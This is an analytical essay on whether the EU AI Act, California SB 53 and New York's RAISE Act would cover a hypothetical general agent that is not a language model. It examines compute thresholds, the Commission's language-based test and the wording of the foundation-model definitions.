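# Whether legal definitions of general-purpose and frontier AI models would cover systems that are not language models

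## The laws in force and the AI systems they may miss

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that places safety and transparency duties on developers of the most capable AI models. Legislators wrote the definitions of which models these laws cover when the leading models were language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. Developers can also build AI that doesn't use language, and it is mostly unclear how the definitions would apply to a powerful system of that kind.

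An imaginary company trains a general agent entirely in simulation. The agent learns by driving vehicles, running machine tools, managing a simulated port and playing thousands of games, and by the end of training it can learn to operate an unfamiliar machine within an hour. Its training included no language, and it cannot produce any. Training took 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, five times the threshold in the California and New York laws. The company now wants to sell the agent in Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Buffalo, and its lawyers have to work out whether it must produce a safety framework, register or report incidents. The agent is plainly big enough, but the lawyers can't easily tell whether it is the kind of system the laws cover.

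### The three laws at the end of 2026

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. As of early December 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law, but developers do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. All three laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

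| Law | Defined term | Compute figure | Applies from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | 10^23 FLOP (Commission guidance) | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | As above | As above |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General |
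| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | 1 January 2027 | New York Attorney General and an office of the Department of Financial Services |

The EU AI Act's penalties chapter has applied since August 2025, except for the article on fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which has applied since 2 August 2026. That article lets the Commission fine those providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American penalties are much smaller. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

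In New York, two bodies administer the RAISE Act. DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November and will receive incident reports. A new unit under the Attorney General will bring lawsuits, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

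Of the changes lawmakers made around these laws in 2026, New York's matters most for the invented agent. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an overhauled version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states, explains that the original covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, along with models distilled from such a model (trained to imitate it). The amended version covers only a "foundation model" above 10^26 operations. At ordinary rental prices for chips, the agent's training run would cost several hundred million dollars, so the December text would have covered it on size and cost alone. Lawmakers made most of the amendments to bring New York into line with California, and they adopted the narrower term as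 part of those changes.

The EU's amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, looks much less important here. It entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and clarified the AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models. DLA Piper's list of its key elements does not include a new definition of those models. The list can't replace the amended text, but it would probably have mentioned a change to the definition on which the whole chapter on them rests.

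California added two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI developers and how. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a scheme for designating independent verifiers and a registry of auditors due by 2029, but no change to the models that SB 53 covers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since joined the two states with its own frontier law.

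The larger threat to the state laws is federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state ones. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in 2025, and two drafts in Congress would go further. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state laws and let the federal government stop model releases. Neither had become law by early December. On 18 November, StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) still described one preemption proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft. Cooley's advice from the spring that both state laws stand until Congress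 or the courts act therefore still holds.

### A gate, then a threshold

All three laws apply two tests to a model. The first is whether the model is general, meaning it can do many different tasks, and the second is whether its training compute reaches a set threshold. The state laws use the term "foundation model" for the first test, and duties arise only if a model passes both. The EU uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Passing the first test is enough to bring basic duties there, and passing the second, set at 10^25 FLOP, adds heavier ones.

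A good data-centre chip of the early 2020s can sustain roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 chips would pass 10^23 operations in about 40 minutes, 10^25 in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. The invented agent would need the whole cluster for nearly five months.

These numbers also carry different legal weight. The 10^26 figure is a fixed part of the state definitions, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside them. Under the European Act's *Article 51*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model above 10^25 is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also decide to put a model in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^23 figure has the least authority because it comes from guidelines the Commission published on 18 July 2025, not from the Act. It is half of what the Commission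 calls an indicative criterion, a working test for identifying general-purpose AI models. The other half requires that the model be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The presumption in Article 51 applies only to "a general-purpose AI model". The agent fails the output half of the Commission's test for such a model, so its 5 × 10^26 operations cannot place it in the upper tier. The state laws have no such output test. Under those laws, the company's lawyers would argue over whether simulated experience is a broad data set and whether steering and gripping count as generality of output.

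The answer matters because the rest of each state law depends on the same term. AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), defines both "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" by reference to a frontier model. If the agent escaped its developer's control and killed someone, SB 53 would require a report only if the agent was a frontier model. The developer would then have 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if more people were in imminent danger. California encourages voluntary reports about foundation models below the threshold, but that provision also excludes anything that is not a foundation model.

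The agent would still clearly count as AI under all three laws, because their basic definitions cover any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual environments. The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for, so once they take effect, they could cover the agent if it were used in, say, a power station. The duties on general-purpose and frontier models, by contrast, exist because some models warrant oversight however customers use them.

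Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers things outside the law's purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses things within that purpose. A compute threshold with no gate would be over-inclusive because it would cover an enormous model that can only forecast weather. Adding a gate fixes that, but risks excluding a dangerous system with an unfamiliar design.

California has seen both complaints, that a law covers too much and that it covers too little. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Xinhua, he objected that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether a system was deployed somewhere risky, which is mainly a worry about over-inclusion. Its successor, SB 53, opens with sixteen legislative findings. In one of them, the legislature acknowledges a gap in coverage related to scale, since foundation models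 from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. None of the findings discusses advanced systems that are not foundation models, although they describe the danger broadly, as one from "advanced artificial intelligence systems".

Missing a dangerous system is a worse error than covering a harmless one. These laws mostly require disclosure, and publishing a framework and a report is a modest expense for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. If the law misses a dangerous system, the authorities may not learn about it until it causes an accident. This is a reason to tolerate some over-inclusion at the very top of the compute scale. The reason is much weaker lower down, where developers are smaller and the paperwork takes a bigger share of their money.

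### Language models and the alternatives

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its training begins with self-supervised learning. The developer feeds it text with the next word or word fragment hidden, and the network assigns a probability to each possible continuation. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability. This process repeats trillions of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. The model learns a great deal about the world as a by-product of predicting what people write. Further training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions.

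Non-language systems, whose main abilities come from somewhere other than a model trained to generate language, fall into four broad kinds.

Some AI systems use self-supervised learning, as language models do, but train on data other than text. They learn to predict missing stretches of video, the next movement of a robot arm or the next letter of a genome. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, trained on more than a million hours of internet video by predicting abstract representations of hidden parts of the video rather than their pixels. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of a robot arm in a laboratory that was not in its training data. Systems of this kind are the most similar to language models, since only the modality (the kind of input or output) is different.

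Reinforcement-learning agents get their data by trying actions, and they adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. Training can start without a fixed collection of examples, which makes any law that refers to a data set awkward to apply. Danijar Hafner and colleagues described one such system, Dreamer, in *Nature* in 2025. Dreamer builds a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action, and practises on its predictions. It learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft without watching any human play. The invented agent is similar to Dreamer but much larger.

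A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit rules, logic or search written by programmers. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 (2025), a network proposes extra points and lines for a geometry problem, and a logic engine works out everything that follows from them. If the engine can't find a proof, the network proposes other additions. Much of the system's ability comes from code that isn't trained, so training compute can be a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

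Brain-like systems use principles from neuroscience. Many learn continually, with no separate training phase before release, and some run on chips whose artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes, as biological neurons do. Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project, copies the repeating columns of the human cortex and learns an object's shape by moving a sensor over it. Monty is far below any threshold in these laws, but a much larger successor might have no finished training run whose operations anyone could count.

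These kinds overlap. The network in AlphaGeometry 2 is a language model that writes in a formal notation for geometry, and Dreamer's world model learns partly by self-supervision. The leading commercial models now also combine training methods. They start with self-supervised pre-training, mostly on text but also on images and sound, and then go through a great deal of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

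Both state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 operations. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does so in wording almost identical to California's. As Cooley points out, a model could therefore start below the threshold and cross it after pre-training.

Whether a system is a "language model" is therefore a matter of degree. A developer could use a tenth of the training compute for reinforcement learning in one model, half in the next and 99% in the one after that. By the third model, the initial training on text would be only a small preliminary step. At some point "language model" would no longer be an accurate name, but nobody has defined that point. None of the three statutory definitions contains the phrase. The Commission's indicative criterion comes closest to drawing a line, and it depends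 on what a model can generate, regardless of how it learned to do so.

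## The European definition and the Commission's language test

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without mentioning language, but the Commission's working test for applying that definition depends heavily on whether a model can produce language or turn text into pictures. The definition and the test lead to the same result for most models. The simulated agent is harder to classify because it probably meets the statutory definition read on its own but does not meet the Commission's test.

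### The statutory definition, phrase by phrase

The official English wording, which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 3*, starts with "an AI model", a term the Act does not define. In the German legal commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, Ukrow (2025) regards this gap as a problem because the legislators also wanted to distinguish models clearly from the systems that contain them. The legislators gave some guidance in recital 97, which says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that basis, the agent's trained network is the model, and the software connecting it to a crane or a lathe belongs to the system around it.

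The model must have "significant generality", and it must be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. These two conditions decide most cases. The word "competently" excludes a model that attempts many tasks but does them all badly, and "distinct" excludes one that does the same task in many slightly different settings. The Act does not define significant generality or set a minimum number of tasks or a standard of competence.

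The remaining conditions are easier to meet. It must be possible to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", which the agent's developer could hardly deny while offering it to hauliers, factories and port operators. The definition applies however the model reaches the market. Under recital 97 (reproduced in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*), a company that builds its own model into its own product and sells the product has also placed the model on the market. The developer therefore could not avoid the definition by selling finished crane controllers in Rotterdam. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Ukrow thinks this exception is superfluous because Article 2(8) already exempts such work. In any case, the exception would not help the developer once the agent was on sale.

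None of these conditions concerns how a model works inside, or whether its output consists of words, pictures or movements of a steering wheel.

### Self-supervision as an example

One clause of the definition mentions a training method and is easy to misread as a condition. It comes straight after "an AI model", opens with "including where", and refers to models trained on a large amount of data by "self-supervision at scale". Language models begin their training this way, as do many large models of video and proteins. The simulated agent learned by trial and reward, so if self-supervision were a condition, the definition would exclude it and every other system trained purely by reinforcement learning.

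The word "including" in Article 3(63) means that the definition isn't limited to self-supervised models, just as a parking rule for "vehicles, including where they run on diesel" also applies to electric cars. Deleting the clause about self-supervision would leave the same models covered. The clause's likely purpose is to stop providers of language models from arguing that their models can't be general because their basic training consists of a single task, predicting hidden text.

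The English wording alone can't settle the point, because every language version of an EU law is equally authentic and the Court of Justice compares them when they differ. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists 24 language versions of the Act. The German text, which Ukrow reprints, has "einschließlich der Fälle, in denen" ("including the cases in which"), and the French has "y compris lorsque" ("including when"). In both, as in the English, self-supervised models are only some of the models covered.

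Comparing language versions can also expose translation errors. Ukrow finds one in the German text, which uses different expressions for "high-impact capabilities" in Articles 3 and 51, while the English and French texts each use a single term. The self-supervision clause has no such mismatch between the three languages.

Some guides to the Act still misstate the definition by making self-supervised training a requirement. INNOQ's *Article 3*, part of a browsable version of the Act, does this by leaving out the words "including where". German slides from the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), a computer-science society, list self-supervised training as an element of the definition, alongside general usability and the ability to do many tasks. A developer of reinforcement-learning agents who relied on either guide would wrongly conclude that the rules for general-purpose models can't apply.

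The recitals support the broader reading. They are not binding, but courts use them to work out what the legislators meant. In recital 97 the legislators wrote that the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality and its ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. They added that developers typically train these models through "various methods, such as self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning". That list includes the agent's own training method. In Ukrow's account, the German recital lists supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning but not self-supervision. It would be strange to treat self-supervision as essential when the German recital omits it.

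Self-supervision matters more in recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters (the network's weights), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered to display significant generality". A model could also be general for other reasons. Read literally, the recital goes too far, because it would make any such model general, however narrow its use. The Commission has not gone that far, and treats a large model built only to forecast the weather as outside the definition.

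Recital 99 describes large generative models as "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they can flexibly generate content such as text, audio, images or video. Models that output steering commands or gripper movements could still qualify, since this is only an example, though such outputs would be an odd kind of content. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating models in the Act's upper tier, is firmer evidence that the legislators had more than language in mind. It mentions biological sequences as a possible type of input or output, which would make little sense if a general-purpose model had to work in words.

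### The indicative criterion

Developers have to classify their own models, and "significant generality" is hard to check, so the European Commission set out a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under paragraph 17, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model is that its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or audio (including speech), or turn text into images or video.

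The compute half builds on recital 98. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure can stand for both. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable one at present.

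The Commission justifies the output half of the test in paragraph 19. Models that generate language can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and in the Commission's view "[n]o other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". It includes image and video generators on weaker grounds. It accepts that they usually have a narrower range of capabilities than language models, but thinks turning text into pictures is flexible enough to serve many distinct tasks.

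This was a fair description of the models on sale in 2025, and the strongest general models at the end of 2026 still work in language. But it is a much weaker argument for using language as a dividing line. It shows that models with language tend to be general, which is a good reason to presume that a large language model is covered, but it doesn't show that a model without language is narrow. A network can store what it has learned about friction or traffic in its weights and plan by predicting the results of possible actions, without producing a word. The Commission compares language only with images and video before drawing its conclusion about every other modality. It doesn't discuss physical action, which is the modality that matters most for the simulated agent.

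The Commission has also applied the criterion inconsistently. One of its examples is a model that increases the resolution of images. This model turns images into images, so it shouldn't pass a test that requires text-to-image generation, but the Commission treats it as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images". This reasoning is probably left over from an earlier draft, in which any image output was enough. The result for that model is the same either way, because increasing resolution is too narrow a task to count as general. But the inconsistency could matter for a versatile video model that needs no text prompt, because its developer can't be sure whether the AI Office would apply the "text-to-video" wording literally.

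Under paragraph 20, a model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model is also general-purpose if it fails the criterion but, "exceptionally", has that generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks.

### A speech transcriber and the simulated agent

The Commission illustrates the first kind of exception with a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. The model meets both halves of the criterion because it outputs text and its training compute is ten times the required figure. But the statutory definition depends on what the model can do. If it can only transcribe speech competently, the Commission considers its range of tasks narrow and does not classify it as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission applies the same reasoning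 to models that only read text aloud, compose music from prompts or produce sound effects.

The simulated agent is the opposite case. It has 5,000 times the necessary compute but fails the criterion on output. The statutory question is again what the model can do. Driving, machining, running a port and playing games are, on an ordinary reading, a wide range of distinct tasks, so the agent would be a general-purpose AI model under paragraph 20. To avoid this result, the Commission would have to treat everything the agent does as one narrow activity, such as "control", much as it groups chess and video games together in another example.

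The statutory definition therefore decides both cases, but the two developers start from different presumptions. The transcriber is presumed to be covered, so its developer has to explain why the model is narrow. The agent's developer has no commercial reason to challenge the presumption that its model falls outside the definition. Nothing in Article 3(63) supports this difference. The article is neutral about architecture and output, and it was the Commission that added a starting assumption favouring systems without language.

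How much this matters depends on the word "exceptionally". It could be a forecast that very few general models will lack language, which was accurate when the Commission wrote it, or a demand for unusually strong proof, for which the Act offers no basis. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests the first, milder reading. It calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" and omits "exceptionally" when it accepts that models below the compute threshold may still qualify. It doesn't discuss models that, like the agent, have enough compute but not the required kind of output.

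### What changed between April and July 2025

An earlier version of the test made it easier to see how non-language systems could qualify. The AI Office published that version in April 2025 in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025).

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
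| Output | Text and/or images | Language as text or audio, text-to-image, text-to-video |
| Effect of meeting the test | Rebuttable presumption | Indication, with exceptions |
| Models with other outputs | May count if comparably general and capable | Count "exceptionally", if general and capable |
| Example of such a model being covered | A speech-only model with strong benchmark results | None |

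The Commission explained the tenfold rise in the compute threshold in a footnote. Academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the models behind the lower figure for research only, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The higher threshold leaves out some small developers but does not affect the agent, whose training compute is far above both figures.

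The loss of the speech example matters more here. In the draft, a developer had trained a model on speech alone with 10^23 FLOP, and benchmarks indicated that it could do a similar range of tasks to general-purpose text models, about as well. The draft treated the model as covered even though it failed the output test of the time. Since July the Commission has counted speech as language, so a similar model with slightly more training compute would now meet the criterion directly. The final Guidelines dropped the example without replacing it. Of the ten worked examples in this part, one is a language model trained on a broad range of text, which is covered, and the other nine are models outside the definition. None of the ten resembles a general agent.

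The two versions also treat computer code differently. In April, the AI Office gave a model trained only on code as an example of one out of scope, because it considered coding a narrow set of tasks. In July, the Commission counted code as a form of text and dropped that example. Coding can count as one task or hundreds, depending on how finely it is divided, and the same is true of operating machines, which is a reason to be cautious about calling a system narrow.

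### Who would have to prove generality

In the Guidelines, the European Commission assigns a burden of proof only for the upper tier of general-purpose models. A provider whose general-purpose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but must supply the evidence. The Commission doesn't say who has to prove that a model is or isn't general-purpose in the first place.

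In practice, the agent's developer would be the first to decide whether its model meets the criterion. If it found that the model did not, it could file nothing. It could also ask the AI Office, which encourages informal contact while a model is still in training, but a company that expects an unwelcome answer has little reason to ask. The Commission would then have to notice the agent, conclude that it is a general-purpose model and defend that conclusion. In EU law, an authority that fines a company normally has to prove the infringement. Because the duties apply only to providers of general-purpose models, the Commission would most likely have to prove that the agent is one.

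The Commission might struggle to get evidence that the agent is general-purpose. The Act lets it demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate their models, but the company could object that it isn't such a provider. Outside evidence might be enough to start a case. Sales brochures aimed at five industries, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the agent is narrow. Customers could also help, because downstream providers have a right to complain to the AI Office. The Act defines a downstream provider as one whose system integrates "an AI model" of any kind, so a crane manufacturer that had built the agent into its products would qualify.

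It is harder to say what the evidence would have to establish. The Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. In April the AI Office said that benchmarks could help in some cases but were "still too immature" to be reliable criteria for classification, and in July the Commission said only that it may take them into account in future. The draft's speech example is a poor guide for the agent, because it depended on whether the model could do much the same tasks as a text model. An agent that can't write would fail that comparison however many machines it could run. The draft's general rule suited the agent better, because it required a comparable *level* of generality without specifying which tasks the model had to perform.

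Under Ukrow's broader standard, a model has significant generality if it suits broad use by the public, if developers can adapt it to a wide range of tasks, or if it can support very different private or commercial tasks. The agent meets at least the last two conditions. But Ukrow's examples of generally applicable functions, taken from the Council's negotiating position on the Act, include speech recognition and translation, while the Commission excludes a model that only transcribes speech.

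The wording of the Act may explain this disagreement. The English text uses "significant generality", while the German uses "erhebliche allgemeine Verwendbarkeit", which is closer to "considerable general usability". A transcriber does only one thing, but hospitals, courts and broadcasters can all use it. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, similarly summarises the definition as covering models that people can deploy for various purposes. In either language, the Act separately requires that a model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which favours the Commission's result. The agent is general in both senses. A robot model that only picked up objects, but did so in every kind of warehouse and factory, would be harder to classify.

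The most persuasive evidence that the agent itself is general would probably be its performance on machines it was not trained on, in several unrelated fields. Annex XIII uses similar measures for the upper tier, including the number of tasks a model can do without additional training and its ability to learn new, distinct ones. Those criteria apply only to models that are already general-purpose, but they are the closest the Act comes to describing how to measure generality.

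If the agent is general-purpose, its compute presumptively puts it in the upper tier as well. Its provider would go from having no duties under this chapter to having the heaviest set, and should already have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass 10^25 FLOP. The provider would also carry the burden of proving that the model doesn't belong in the upper tier.

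### Legal weight and practice in 2026

The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (paragraph 9). But they set out the interpretation on which the Commission will base its enforcement. Since only the Commission enforces these duties, most companies will follow its interpretation until a court rejects it.

EU courts generally expect the Commission to justify any departure from its published guidelines, but this would give the agent's developer little protection against an unexpected classification. The Commission could classify the agent as general-purpose without departing from the Guidelines, because paragraph 9 provides for case-by-case assessment and paragraph 20 expressly allows for general models that fail the criterion. If the developer challenged that decision, the judges would start from Article 3(63) and would be free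 to give the language test no weight.

Neither the definition nor the test seems to have changed in 2026. In May, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carried the July 2025 version and listed no revision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus amended other parts of Article 3, including by clarifying the definition of "safety component" and adding definitions of small and mid-sized companies. In October, after those amendments had taken effect, artificialintelligenceact.eu still showed the definition in Article 3(63) in its original words.

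Enforcement has barely begun. By early December, four months after the Commission's power to fine providers took effect, no public decision appeared to have applied paragraph 20 to a system without language.

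## The foundation-model definition in California and New York

California and New York have no equivalent of the Commission's language test. Whether the simulated agent is a frontier model there depends on three phrases that neither legislature explained. A general agent fits these phrases better than it fits the Commission's test, but one of them, "trained on a broad data set", could still exclude it.

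### Three definitions, one inside another

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model in three steps in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code. An "artificial intelligence model" is an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained "on a broad data set", "designed for generality ...", and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Section 1420 of New York's amended RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, repeats these definitions almost word for word.

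A model has to meet all three conditions, which excludes narrow systems such as a weather model, however large. The Commission's speech transcriber comes closer, because its training recordings probably cover all sorts of subjects and its transcripts can be about anything. But it would not meet the definition unless further training could adapt it to many other tasks.

None of these definitions mentions language or self-supervised learning. Both laws do mention language later, where they require a developer releasing a frontier model to publish, among other things, the languages the model supports and its "modalities of output". The agent's developer could write "none" for languages and "vehicle and machine control" for modalities.

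The definitions also separate frontier developers from large frontier developers, whose revenues, including those of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have to publish a safety framework, and only they face the civil penalties. If the agent's developer were a start-up with no sales yet, it would still have to produce a short transparency report and incident reports, but neither state's Attorney General could seek those penalties if it failed to do so.

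In California, the term "foundation model" also matters below the compute threshold. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers who warn of a catastrophic risk, and it defines that risk by reference to foundation models of any size. Suppose a company with a huge language model also builds a smaller general agent. An employee who warned that the agent could kill people would have this protection only if the agent was a foundation model. (California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking would still apply.)

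### Where the wording came from

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that developers can adapt to many downstream tasks. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues trace California's wording to this definition in a 2026 collection of AI definitions from the policy organisation Aspen Digital.

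The European Parliament then wrote its own definition of a foundation model while negotiating the AI Act. It adopted the definition in June 2023 as part of its amendments, which passed by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law firm Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* quotes the definition, under which a foundation model is "trained on broad data at scale" and "designed for generality of output".

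| | Stanford, 2021 | European Parliament, 2023 | California, 2025, and New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | "broad data" | "broad data" | "a broad data set" |
| Training method | "generally using self-supervision" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Scale | "at scale" | "at scale" | Not in this definition; 10^26 operations for a frontier model |
| Output | Not mentioned | "designed for generality of output" | The same |
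| Tasks | "a wide range of downstream tasks" | "a wide range of distinctive tasks" | The same |

The Parliament dropped self-supervision and added the condition about output. California then dropped "at scale" and relied on the compute threshold to address size. The word "distinctive" is good evidence that California borrowed from the Parliament's text, because most drafters would have written "distinct", as the EU's negotiators did in the final Act. Those negotiators also dropped the term "foundation model" and brought self-supervision back as an example. California and New York now use a definition very close to one that the EU considered and abandoned.

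California's definition omits self-supervision, which modestly strengthens the case that it covers the agent. The drafters could easily have kept the term, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did when it defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "generally uses self-supervision". Lenhart and colleagues describe California's change as the removal of technical implementation details, which suggests that the drafters wanted a definition that didn't depend on how developers train their models. But the word "generally" meant that self-supervision was never a strict requirement, even in Stanford's definition. Omitting the phrase removes an argument that the agent's developer might have used against coverage, but it is weak evidence that the drafters were thinking about other training methods.

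California made one change to the Parliament's wording on data, replacing "broad data" with "a broad data set". This may weaken the case for coverage, because a data set is more definite than data.

### What makes a data set broad

In ordinary use, a data set is a collection that someone could copy, count or describe. The developer of a language model has one before training starts. The agent produced its experience as it trained, so its developer could argue that no data set ever existed, even if the company stored that experience and replayed it many times.

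If a model was trained on a data set, that data set must also be broad, but the laws don't specify in what respect. Breadth is best read as variety of content, meaning the range of subjects or situations the data covers. Size alone isn't enough, because a million hours of film from one stretch of motorway would be a huge but narrow data set. Breadth also can't require several kinds of data, because that would exclude text-only models, which were among the best-known foundation models when Stanford coined the term.

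California's legislative record supports this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a July hearing, describes foundation models as AI tools pre-trained on data covering "a wide range of knowledge and skills". It contrasts them with older predictive systems, which developers train on "small, specific datasets". The agent's experience covers many skills, from parking a lorry to scheduling ships, and isn't specific to any one of them.

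The developer might reply that all of this came from a single simulator, with one physics engine and one team choosing its contents. That argument is fair if the thousands of games are minor variations on a few, but much weaker for driving, machining and port management, which have little in common except the software that simulated them. A court would probably care more about what the agent encountered than about how many programs produced it.

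Biological data is harder to judge. A collection of genomes might include every branch of life but contain only genetic sequences. Whether it counts as broad depends on whether a court measures breadth by the range of species or the range of subjects, which the statutes don't specify.

### Whether actions are outputs

The phrase "designed for generality of output" raises separate questions about what "designed" and "output" mean. "Output" is easier to interpret, and it almost certainly includes actions.

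Both states define an AI model as a system whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A command that turns a steering wheel fits that description more directly than a paragraph of text does. Courts normally give a word the same meaning throughout a set of definitions, so steering commands would probably also count as outputs in the definition of "foundation model."

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more explicit in its July analysis, which counts "movement", along with text and sound, among the things an AI system can produce. The passage comes from a general introduction to AI and isn't a comment on the foundation-model definition. But the committee repeated it in its September analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025), and nothing in either document suggests that the committee had a narrower meaning in mind for foundation models.

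The definition of catastrophic risk also strongly suggests that legislators understood the law to cover physical actions. It includes a frontier model engaging, without meaningful human oversight, in conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it.

A language model produces one word fragment from a fixed vocabulary at every step, but its output is general because long sequences of those fragments can become a contract, a poem or a computer program. Similarly, the agent produces the same short list of numbers for steering, speed and grip at every step, and long sequences of those numbers can unload a ship or cut a gear. The developer could argue that the agent's output isn't general because each step has the same form, but that reasoning would also exclude language models.

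### Whether the developer's intention decides

"Designed" could refer to what the developer intended or to what it built. The difference hardly matters for the agent, because the company set out to make a general agent and markets it as one.

Whether the definition depends on the developer's intention matters much more when a model can do things its developer didn't expect. Suppose a company trains a model to predict traffic from street cameras, and customers then find that it can also run warehouses and inspect bridges. If intention decides, the model isn't a foundation model, however general it is. This would be a strange result. Lenhart and colleagues explain that legislators became interested in foundation models because they could do many tasks that nobody had specifically designed or trained them to do. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text, and its users discovered much of what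 else it could do.

The EU's definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether a model "displays" significant generality. A court applying the state laws could reach a similar result by judging design from observable features. American courts have often done this with laws on products "designed for" some use, giving more weight to how the product works and how the seller markets it than to what the maker says it intended. The traffic company could then rely on its original plan only until it knew about the other uses and started selling the model for them. Even then, a court would have to decide whether selling an unchanged model for new purposes amounts to designing it for them. The definition might not cover a model whose generality was purely accidental.

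Under the observable-features approach, a company also couldn't avoid the definition by relabelling its product. If the developer renamed the agent "PortManager" and removed every other use from the brochure, the network could still drive lorries and operate lathes.

### What adaptability requires

The definition requires a model to be "adaptable" to many tasks, which is less demanding than the EU's requirement that it can competently perform them. A model that performs poorly at release could qualify if modest further training would make it good at many tasks. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 is a small-scale example, since it could control a robot only after further training on robot recordings.

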